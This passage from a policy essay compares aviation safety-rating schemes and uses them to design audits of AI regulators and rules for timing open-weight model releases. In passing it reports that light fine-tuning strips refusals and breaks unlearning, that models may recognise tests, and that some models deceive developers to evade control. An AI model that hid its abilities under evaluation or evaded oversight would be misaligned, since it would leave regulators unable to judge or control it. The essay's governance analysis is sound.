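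A separate dispute makes the charge sound more plausible than it is. Mexico had withdrawn airlines' take-off and landing slots at Mexico City's main airport and forced cargo carriers to move elsewhere. The US Department of Transportation said this broke the two countries' air transport agreement, and in 2025 it restricted Mexican airlines' flights in response. The restrictions were openly about market access and had nothing to do with the safety rating. In November 2026, CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes* reported that the department had lifted its restrictions on flights from Mexico City while the FAA's safety audit was still under way.

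The Department of Transportation has been willing to punish Mexico openly over airport slots, which weakens the theory that it needs safety ratings to disguise such penalties. One restriction was also eased during the safety audit, a small sign that the two processes run separately. Still, the FAA is part of the department, and the two kinds of restriction feel much the same to an airline that wants a new route.

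### Who rates the strongest regulators?

The FAA doesn't rate itself, and the aircraft that most damaged its reputation, the Boeing 737 MAX, was one it had approved. On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acting on a faulty reading from one sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

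Most of the world had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the MAX, but that reliance broke down within three days of the second crash. China and Indonesia grounded the plane on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, a few hours before the FAA did.

The FAA could reply that it waited for evidence linking the two crashes and acted when satellite data and wreckage provided it. The other regulators acted on less evidence, but their early decisions were sound because grounding an aircraft unnecessarily means losing some flights, while waiting too long may lead to a third crash.

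Foreign authorities also refused to rely on the FAA's judgment of when the MAX was safe again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. EASA and Canada's regulator reviewed and test-flew it themselves, then approved it in January 2021 with some requirements of their own. China did not set its conditions for a return until December 2021.

None of the aviation schemes had downgraded the FAA. IASA could not put it in Category 2, because IASA covers only other countries. The EU list bans airlines, and the fault was in the design of an aircraft. ICAO does audit the United States, and its questions for countries that build aircraft cover design approval, but no public ICAO warning prompted these decisions. Large authorities stopped relying on the FAA for one aircraft, which they could do because they employ engineers who can review a design. A country without such engineers could ground the MAX, but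 then had to choose whose approval to follow.

The FAA's suspended 2022 policy treats contracted-out oversight as a warning sign in a foreign regulator. But before the crashes, the FAA itself had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on the MAX. This practice is legal and common, and ICAO's standards allow it as long as the regulator supervises the people it delegates to. Still, a foreign team applying the FAA's own risk indicators to the FAA would have had reason to ask about the delegation.

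Europe has a similar gap. The 2015 regulation mentions that Malta, Estonia and Greece had raised or dealt with problems at their own airlines, after EASA's inspections and national audits. The EU handled these cases through its internal system and did not name the airlines on its published list. That system may well be stricter than the list, since EASA has more access to member states than to other countries, but foreign governments see a list of only non-EU airlines.

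### Who gets to see the findings?

The FAA sends its detailed reports only to other US officials and the regulator concerned. When it downgraded Mexico, it said publicly that it had found "several areas of noncompliance" but did not list them (Mexico News Daily, *US proceeds with downgrade to Mexico’s aviation safety rating*).

Mexico could fill this gap by publishing the report it receives, but it has chosen not to. When journalists asked for the files of the 2026 audit and the correspondence with the FAA, the Mexican regulator sealed them for five years on grounds of national security, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). This weakens the charge of protectionism, because a government that believed the findings were a pretext would have good reason to publish them.

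There are reasonable arguments for removing some details from audit findings, or for waiting to publish until the decision is final, but they hardly justify withholding the main findings for years after the rating has taken effect. Inspectors may be more candid if their words won't appear in a newspaper, and audit files can contain airlines' confidential data. Publishing a preliminary finding can also damage an airline over a fault that the regulator fixes a month later.

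The EU shows that more openness is possible by giving its reasons for each country in its regulations. In 2015 the Commission wrote that Indonesian inspectors, who oversaw around 59 certified operators, had procedures but did not always follow them, recorded few faults, and failed to enforce deadlines for fixing them. An Indonesian airline or a foreign researcher can dispute specific findings like these, but not a category given without reasons.

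Public confidence doesn't show whether downgrades follow safety. In the 2026 European survey, 75% of respondents trusted the EU to update its list without political or economic influence, according to EU Reporter. But only half had heard of the list, so many of the 75% must have been expressing trust in the EU generally.

### When does a rating deserve belief?

A rating would be easier to believe if the rater published its criteria, released evidence that others could check, had no commercial stake in the outcome, and exempted nobody, including itself. No aviation scheme meets all four conditions.

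| Condition | FAA categories | ICAO audits | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, with a clear pass mark | Yes, but no pass mark | Yes, but no pass mark |
| Evidence others can check | No | Partly: public scores, with details for governments | Partly: published reasons, but not all the data |
| No commercial stake | No: US airlines compete with those affected | Mostly, though governments lend many auditors | No: EU airlines compete with those affected |
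| No exempt members | No: the US is outside the scheme | Nearly: six states have never had an audit | Not in practice: the EU mainly polices its own airlines separately |

ICAO's findings follow safety most closely, and ICAO cannot restrict flights. These two facts are probably related. Governments accept an auditor with access to every country partly because its findings don't bind them. They keep the power to restrict flights for themselves, and they also have commercial interests.

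The third condition may be impossible to meet fully, because almost every country with enough experts to judge a foreign regulator also has its own airlines or manufacturers. This is why checkable evidence matters most. If the FAA had published its 2021 findings on Mexico, other regulators could have judged for themselves whether those findings justified Category 2, and the FAA's stake in the outcome would have mattered much less.

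## What would a rating of AI regulators examine?

No international body audits AI regulators the way ICAO audits aviation regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to proposing one. It suggests that governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), an idea based partly on ICAO. The IAIO would certify countries and leave each country's regulator to deal with its own companies.

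A group of states, perhaps only a few major ones at first, would agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. The IAIO would check whether each country's rules meet those standards and whether the country enforces them. It could also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do so. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

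Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains that the IAIO could make both bans a condition of certification. A country would then have to punish uncertified countries to keep its own certificate, whereas ICAO lets each government decide whether to do so. Under the IAIO, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the penalty, which should make it much harder to exempt a friendly country.

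But if a failed audit automatically closed export markets, governments would fight over every finding and over who sits on the IAIO's board. Trager and colleagues foresee some of this and want the board to include members from countries with and without frontier developers.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify a Kyrgyz aircraft, but can't tell whether engineers used an uncertified country's model to design a washing machine. Model weights that anyone can download don't pass through customs. If the United States or China failed certification, other countries would have to give up many goods to enforce the ban, so they would probably look for a reason not to.

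Later work has gone in other directions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites the certification proposal, recommends a conditional AI safety treaty.

An older paper, *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021), is more useful for deciding what an auditor should examine. It warns of two common failures. The first is that a certificate holder may not do in practice what the certificate stands for. For example, a country could pass an AI law, receive its certificate and never test a model. The second is that the whole programme may miss its goals. Every country could meet the standard while dangerous models were still released, because the standard covered the wrong things.

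### What should an auditor ask?

ICAO's eight critical elements translate fairly well into questions about AI. Governments have not agreed on a set of questions, so the ones below are one possible version.

| Critical element | Question for an AI regulator |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | Does a law let the regulator stop a release, including an open-weight one? |
| 2. Specific regulations | Do published rules specify which models need review and which test results are too dangerous? |
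| 3. State system and functions | Does one body clearly have the job, with its own budget and a head whom ministers can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding? |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Can its own staff test a frontier model, or do they only read the developer's tests? |
| 5. Guidance, tools and information | Does it have secure computers, current tests and access to intelligence about threats? |
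| 6. Approval obligations | Does it get the finished model early enough to test it before release? |
| 7. Surveillance obligations | Does it keep checking models after release, and those that developers use only internally? |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Does it investigate incidents, confirm that the developer has fixed the cause, and punish those who don't? |

The fifth element would need revising most often. An aviation handbook can stay useful for a decade, but a test that the best models failed last year may be too easy now. Cihon and colleagues recommend building certification around lasting governance criteria and adjusting the technical ones as AI changes. An auditor might therefore ask when the regulator last replaced its tests and who decided the old ones were out of date, rather than prescribe particular tests.

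The fourth element concerns staff retention. Mexico's aviation inspectors gained experience and then left for better pay, and an AI regulator's testers could likewise leave for the companies they test. An auditor should ask how many testers left in the past year and where they went. The answers might reveal a decline well before it shows in the regulator's published work.

### How could a high score hide a missing power?

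Suppose a country called Norland has an AI Safety Authority. Auditors ask it 80 questions, ten for each critical element, and score it as ICAO would.

| Critical element | Satisfactory answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 8 |
| Regulations | 9 |
| System and functions | 9 |
| Staff | 9 |
| Guidance and tools | 9 |
| Review before release | 9 |
| Surveillance | 8 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 8 |
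| **Total** | **69 out of 80 (86%)** |

Norland has two failures under legislation. The minor one is that the law doesn't protect whistleblowers at small companies. The other is that the authority cannot stop a release. Developers must hand over each new model 30 days before launch, and the authority then publishes its advice.

A developer submits a model whose weights it plans to publish. The authority's testers find that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and they advise against publication. The developer thinks the testers are exaggerating and publishes on day 31. The authority had good staff, good tools and early access, and it reached the right answer, but it had no power to act on it.

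If Norland's parliament gives the authority the power to stop a release, the score rises from 69 to 70 out of 80, or from 86% to 87.5%. A well-written data storage policy would also have added one point.

The average is misleading because a high score on one element can offset a low score on another, whereas stopping a dangerous release takes several elements in sequence. The regulator has to get the model, recognise the danger, and then stop the developer. Suppose Norland's authority gets 95% of dangerous models before release and recognises the danger in 80% of those, but cannot stop a developer determined to publish. Its chance of success against such a developer is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0 = 0. A neighbouring regulator gets only 70% of dangerous models and recognises the danger in half of those, but stops 90% of the releases it recognises as dangerous. It stops 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 32%,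 of dangerous releases, though its audit score could easily be lower than Norland's.

Under the FAA's rule, one deficient element puts a country in Category 2. This would be better than an average but might still miss the problem, because a score of eight out of ten for legislation doesn't look deficient. The PIC/S checklist ranks the legal power to enter factories as critical, which suggests a more precise method. An AI rating could require a regulator to pass a few questions, whatever its total score: whether it can stop a release, has access to the model before release, has staff who can test it, and follows up after incidents.

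### Who can block a release now?

Most of the bodies that exist in December 2026 would fail at least one of those four questions.

| Body | Can it block a release? | What does it get from developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Partly: developers don't need approval, but the EU can order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Technical documents and reports of serious incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Models that developers agree to share |
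| US federal testing centre (CAISI) | No | Models that developers agree to share |
| White House and US Commerce Department | In practice, yes, but without a licensing law | Early access under an unpublished framework |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| China's regulators | Yes, for AI products offered to the Chinese public | Registration before launch |

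The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a developer that ignores its orders. But the EU's AI Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models, so the office would normally act after release, which is too late for published weights.

The UK institute is nearly the opposite of the AI Office. It was set up to test models and do research, and it has far more money for this than its American counterpart, but it issues no licences that it could withhold.

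The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but many people still call it CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

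These warning signs, such as thin funding and departing staff, preceded aviation downgrades. ABC News also reports a more favourable reading of the new reporting line, which is that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. An auditor would want to know whether the centre could still publish a finding that the White House disliked.

### Does the United States have a licensing system?

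*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president's executive order of 2 June, asks for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence.

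Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the whole public lost access. The government lifted the controls after weeks of negotiation. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request, and in July it got clearance for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view in June.

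A White House official told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. But one of CNBC's sources said the government would have to approve which partners get early access in future. The June events fit the source's account better, because a company that has seen a rival lose its customers overnight will not treat a request as optional.

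An auditor would struggle to decide whether the United States passes on the first question. The government has shown that it can stop access to a model, which is better evidence than a legal power it has never used. But Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory approval unless an existing or new statute authorized it. Both June cases also involved models that the companies controlled, so neither shows that the government could stop a developer from publishing weights.

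The rules are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished its framework in August but had not released it a month later. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat favoured and disfavoured companies alike. Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation, where the FAA publishes its checklist.

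The rating would also depend on which part of the government the auditor examines. Audited alone, CAISI would fail because it lacks power, and the Commerce Department might fail because it lacks testers. ICAO avoids this problem by auditing the state as a whole, and an auditor of AI regulators should probably do the same.

### What do the states and China do?

The state laws mostly make developers disclose information. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's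 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

When California's and New York's laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state proposals had shifted from liability towards transparency. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before release. They would earn some points in a rating for surveillance and incident reports, and an audit report might discourage a careless release. But an incident report, even one filed within 72 hours, reaches the state only after the incident has happened.

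China's law comes closest to requiring approval before release. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank that opposes this kind of vetting, writes that China turned registration into licensing and can veto AI products for its citizens. It stresses that the veto covers the content those products may produce. A regulator that is strict about political speech may not be strict about biological weapons, so a rating would have to examine what the reviewers test for. The registration rules are also aimed at services for the Chinese public, and it is less clear how much control they give over model weights that a Chinese company publishes for the rest of the world.

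### What would the bills in Congress change?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, so any of them would supply the power Norland lacked. The proposals differ on other elements.

| Bill | Approval and standards | Who tests the models? |
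|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government-set standards, with power to block a release | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI draft would do best on the checklist because it also covers models before companies use them internally. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would fall short on specific regulations because officials could block a dangerous model but would have no binding federal standard to judge it by.

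A power to block releases is also of little use without testers. Commenting on a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate constrains labs only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It adds that with about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. CAISI could hardly do that testing on $10 million a year. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but the draft might also override the three state laws.

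For now, developers mostly promise to police themselves. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already told the Senate that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

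### Does the EU already downgrade AI assessors?

The AI Act has a procedure that looks like a downgrade. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, need an outside assessment before sale. Notified bodies, which are often private testing companies, carry out these assessments. A national authority designates and monitors each body.

*Article 36* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a national authority that doubts a notified body's competence to investigate and hear the body's side. The authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. If it does, the notified body has ten days to inform the companies it assessed. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about any relevant change, review the certificates already issued, and have any improper ones suspended or withdrawn. Sound certificates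 can remain valid for a time under certain conditions, for example if another notified body takes over.

Article 37 adds a check on the national authority. The Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body, and can ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission may itself restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation (European Commission, *Article 37*).

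Under Article 39, an assessment body from outside the EU can do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. This is a form of recognition, but the EU is judging the body, so the foreign government's AI regulator could lose half its staff without affecting the body's designation. The procedure also applies to particular high-risk products, so the EU can't use it to judge whether another country properly reviews frontier models before release.

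Still, a rating of AI regulators could borrow from these rules. They provide intermediate penalties, which the FAA's two categories lack. They also require someone to review earlier approvals when the approver turns out to be unsound, whereas an aviation downgrade doesn't automatically trigger such a review.

### What is missing?

The first thing missing is an agreed standard for regulators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. That standard applies to companies and doesn't specify how many testers a regulator needs or what should happen when it finds a danger. ICAO, by contrast, had detailed aviation standards for decades before it began auditing.

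The auditor would also need access to models and tests. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Trager and colleagues warn that states might use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier developers' technology. An auditor could avoid some of these problems by watching a regulator test a model, as PIC/S assessors watch factory inspections, without taking a copy of the weights. But the American test for hacking abilities is classified, so a foreign auditor is unlikely to see it.

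Security rules are hard even to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because many of those rules are unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. A rating that excluded them would miss much of what the United States now does about AI.

Incident data is the hardest gap to fill. Researchers could test ICAO's scores, imperfectly, against accidents in well over a hundred countries, but the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so there are hardly any national regulators to compare. Incident counts also depend on definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the state laws', requires no actual harm but leaves out models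 that deceive their developers to evade control. A diligent regulator will also find more incidents than a lazy one, so a simple count would make it look worse. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate, which would at least reduce the number of incidents companies keep to themselves.

Auditors could compare regulators without waiting for enough disasters to judge them by. They could give several regulators the same model, trained to have a dangerous ability that the regulators aren't told about, and see which of them find it. This would test staff and tools in a few weeks, but it would show little about whether a government would let its regulator stop a popular product.

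## Could a downgrade take effect before an irreversible AI release?

Suppose governments rated one another's AI regulators and recognised the approvals of those with good ratings. A downgrade could then prevent harm from an open-weight release only if it took effect before the developer published the weights. Aviation regulators rarely face such a deadline. The EU banned Air Express Algeria only after the airline had flown patients into Europe without authorisation, but the ban still covered every later flight.

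| What the regulator approved | What a later downgrade can still stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| An airline | Later flights to countries that act on the downgrade | Flights already made |
| A medicines factory | Later shipments | Tablets that people have taken |
| An AI model on the developer's servers | Later use in countries that act on the downgrade | Past use |
| Published model weights | The developer's next release | Any copy already downloaded |

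Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor, update or shut down that copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Removing a dangerous model from the websites that share it would slow its spread, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Staff of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai.

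The largest models are also hard to run. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) put the minimum memory for Z.ai's latest open model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Tse and colleagues therefore think the danger from such models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so others don't have to do that difficult work themselves.

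### Could better safeguards make publication less risky?

Most current safeguards don't stay in place after a model is published, which makes a late downgrade more serious. Fine-tuning a model (training it a little more) on a small number of harmful examples can stop it refusing dangerous requests. Some developers instead try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

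Removing dangerous material before training works better, because a user can't easily reactivate knowledge that the model never had. Models trained on filtered data have resisted harmful fine-tuning much more strongly, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, users can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and a model that reasons well enough may work some of it out.

Filtering may also weaken a dangerous ability without removing it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The company said it had reduced the model's hacking skills, but an AI regulator would still have to test how dangerous the remaining skills were. It could reasonably give a developer credit for filtering, but for now it should assume that someone will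 remove the other safeguards.

### How much would a shorter lag help?

A simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose a weakened regulator approves *r* open-weight releases a year, and other countries keep accepting its approvals for *L* years after its decline. Let *q* be the chance that any one approval is for a release that a sound regulator would have refused. If the approvals are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such release is:

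**1 − (1 − q)^(rL)**

If a regulator grants six approvals a year and *q* is 5%, an 18-month lag covers nine approvals, and the chance of at least one bad release is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. With a three-month lag, the chance is about 7%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *q* for an AI regulator. The table shows how much the result depends on *q*.

| Chance that an approval is bad (*q*) | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | 18-month lag |
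|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 37% |
| 20% | 28% | 49% | 87% |

Real approvals would probably not be independent. If ministers press a regulator to approve whatever national companies submit, its mistakes will cluster. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all nine approvals are bad and a 95% chance that none is. The chance of at least one bad release is then only 5%, but a bad outcome means nine dangerous models are released instead of one.

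The value of *q* is also unlikely to stay constant. It would rise as more testers left, and rise further if developers could choose their regulator and took their riskiest models to the weakest one. The later months of a long lag are therefore probably more dangerous than the earlier ones.

### How fast are releases, compared with reviews?

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). It published them on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. The next day, TechNode reported that anyone could run the model independently (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

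Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for 14 days. Cornelißen reported that it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Pakistani minister's disclosure to EASA's suspension of two airlines | About a week |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: launch to published weights | 12 days |
| GLM-5.3: announcement to published weights | 14 days |
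| Air Express Algeria: EU hearing to ban | 20 days |
| Mexico: FAA visit to news of the findings | About two months |
| Mexico: FAA visit to the ruling due in February 2027 | About six months |

The Mexican timetable isn't unusually slow for the FAA. The Mexican regulator said in August that it expected the report within 60 days, according to Vanguardia's *EU concluye evaluación de seguridad aérea a la AFAC de México* (2026). The regulator then had until December to correct the faults. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the whole process takes about 15 times as long as Moonshot took from launch to publication.

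The comparison is a little unfair, because a review of a regulator could start a year before a developer launches a model and finish in time. But if a suspicious approval prompts the review, foreign authorities would have a couple of weeks to do what takes the FAA half a year. EASA's suspension of the Pakistani airlines shows that foreign authorities can act that fast when a government has already admitted the problem, but they are unlikely to when they still have to find it.

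### What could stop a release in time?

There are at least five ways to change the timing. All of them assume that the participating countries have written the rule into their own laws, so that a developer can't legally publish weights without following it.

| Design | How it works | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill period | The developer waits for a fixed time after approval, and other regulators can object | EU countries' 90 days to accept another country's assessment of a medicine |
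| Capability cap | A regulator's rating limits how capable a model it may clear alone | WHO's listing of regulators by function |
| Expiring recognition | Recognition ends on a set date unless the regulator passes a new evaluation | WHO's five-year first listing |
| Automatic freeze | A notice of concern suspends acceptance of the regulator's new approvals | The FAA's suspended 2022 policy |
| Hosted access first | The developer runs the model on its own servers for a minimum period before publishing its weights | Clinical trials, which test a medicine on limited groups before general sale |

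### A standstill before publication

When one EU country has authorised a medicine and its maker wants to sell it in others, those countries have 90 days to accept the first country's assessment. Any of them can object if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. The national regulators then try to settle the dispute among themselves, and if they fail, it goes to the EU level.

In the meantime, patients in the first country can usually still buy the medicine. An AI standstill would have to make the developer wait at home too, because weights published in one country are available everywhere.

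A standstill has a big advantage over a downgrade because other regulators only need to notice that a particular model is dangerous. For a downgrade, they would have to notice that the home regulator has declined, which can take years.

To do that, they would need access to the model and enough time to test it properly. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test what an open-weight model can do after hostile fine-tuning. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines reports doing this before it published its Inkling models. It trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and found that they were no more dangerous than open models already available. It also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access.

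Twelve days is probably too short for foreign regulators to repeat much of this. Z.ai added two weeks of safety evaluation for GLM-5.3 alone, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and its staff already knew the model. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. A standstill of about 30 days would be tight but plausible.

If other regulators objected in time to 80% of bad approvals, the effective *q* would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a bad release during an 18-month lag would fall from 37% to 9%. This is almost as good as cutting the lag to three months. Nobody has shown that regulators can catch 80%, but the calculation suggests that a standstill could make up for a lot of slowness in the ratings.

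The drawback is that every developer has to wait, including the large majority whose models are acceptable. The objecting regulators also have to do some of the work that recognition was supposed to save them. They could limit this by reading the home regulator's test report and asking for the model only when something looked wrong, though a weak regulator's report might not contain the warning signs. Sharing a model with several governments also creates more chances for someone to steal the weights, and a leak would be just as irreversible as a planned release.

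### A cap on what one regulator can clear

Several recent proposals would set stricter release rules for more dangerous models. Tse and colleagues propose three zones. Developers could publish green-zone models in full, but would have to restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and hold back red-zone models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing openness on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stricter conditions as models become more advanced. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* would not allow open-weight release for its top tier.

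These proposals sort models, but a capability cap would also sort regulators by limiting which models each could clear alone. A regulator with a handful of testers could clear a green-zone model alone, but would need a better-rated regulator to agree before it cleared anything more capable. A long lag before a downgrade would then matter less, because a regulator in decline could do only limited damage on its own. WHO's listing by function similarly endorses a regulator for some work and not for the rest.

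The regulators would need to know how capable a model is before its release, which is difficult. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities developed faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can take advantage of security flaws, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in a single version. A regulator that had cleared the previous version might have assumed that the new one was also below its cap. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their scores may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

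The cap would have to be lower for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't monitor the users of open weights or restrict their access. Many of the models that developers most want to publish could exceed that lower cap. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

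A cap is also hard on smaller countries. Only a few governments have the staff to test the most capable models, so the rest would always need a foreign regulator to sign off, often one from a country whose own companies compete with the applicant. This may still be better than treating every regulator as able to test these models.

### Recognition that expires

An expiry date takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. WHO's first listings last five years. The FAA judged that its ratings become unreliable after two years without regular contact.

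Both periods look too long for AI. If a regulator is equally likely to start declining at any point in the term, and the next evaluation always catches the decline, the average lag is half the term. With the earlier inputs of six approvals a year and a *q* of 5%, the results are:

| Length of recognition | Average lag | Chance of a bad release at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Six months | 14% |
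| Two years | One year | 26% |
| Five years | Two and a half years | 54% |

Evaluating every regulator yearly would be a heavy burden in aviation, where ICAO has averaged 12 full audits a year worldwide. But very few countries have frontier AI developers, so a dozen evaluations a year might cover every regulator that matters for the most capable models.

Evaluators would still have to catch a decline when they visit, and a yearly visit could easily become a formality. If they fell behind, they would have to choose, like WHO, between dropping good regulators and extending the deadline. A fixed date also gives developers a reason to rush models through before it. The rule should therefore require the regulator to have valid recognition on the day the developer publishes the weights, not only on the day of approval.

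### A freeze on notice of concern

The FAA's 2022 policy would have held a country's US flights at their current level as soon as the agency gave notice of a reassessment. Under an AI version, other countries would stop accepting a regulator's new approvals until the review ended. This would probably protect people better than the aviation freeze, which lets existing flights continue under the same weak regulator, because the danger an AI freeze can prevent comes entirely from future releases.

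The freeze removes the review time from the lag, but not the time before anyone becomes concerned. Suppose the lag is 18 months, with the regulator getting worse unnoticed for the first 12 and under review for the last six. A freeze at the start of the review cuts the chance of a bad release from 37% to 26%, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than a standstill might achieve.

Foreign authorities would have to notice the warning signs quickly. Some would be public, such as a government cutting the regulator's budget or dismissing its head. Others, such as experienced testers leaving, might be visible only to people who worked with them.

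The FAA's process allowed for a private warning and talks before the formal notice, which let a foreign regulator fix small problems without embarrassment. This would be dangerous for AI, because a regulator that received such a warning might tell a developer, who could then publish the weights before the freeze began. Private talks would be safe only if the regulator had no open-weight release waiting, or if the developer had already agreed to hold it back.

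As with airlines, a mistaken freeze would penalise firms that have done nothing wrong. A short deadline for the review would limit the damage, but reviewers with only a few weeks will make more mistakes.

### Hosted access before weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to release a model. People may be able to use it only through a company's app, send it requests from their own software, fine-tune it on the company's servers, or download the weights. The developer can still withdraw the model until people can download the weights.

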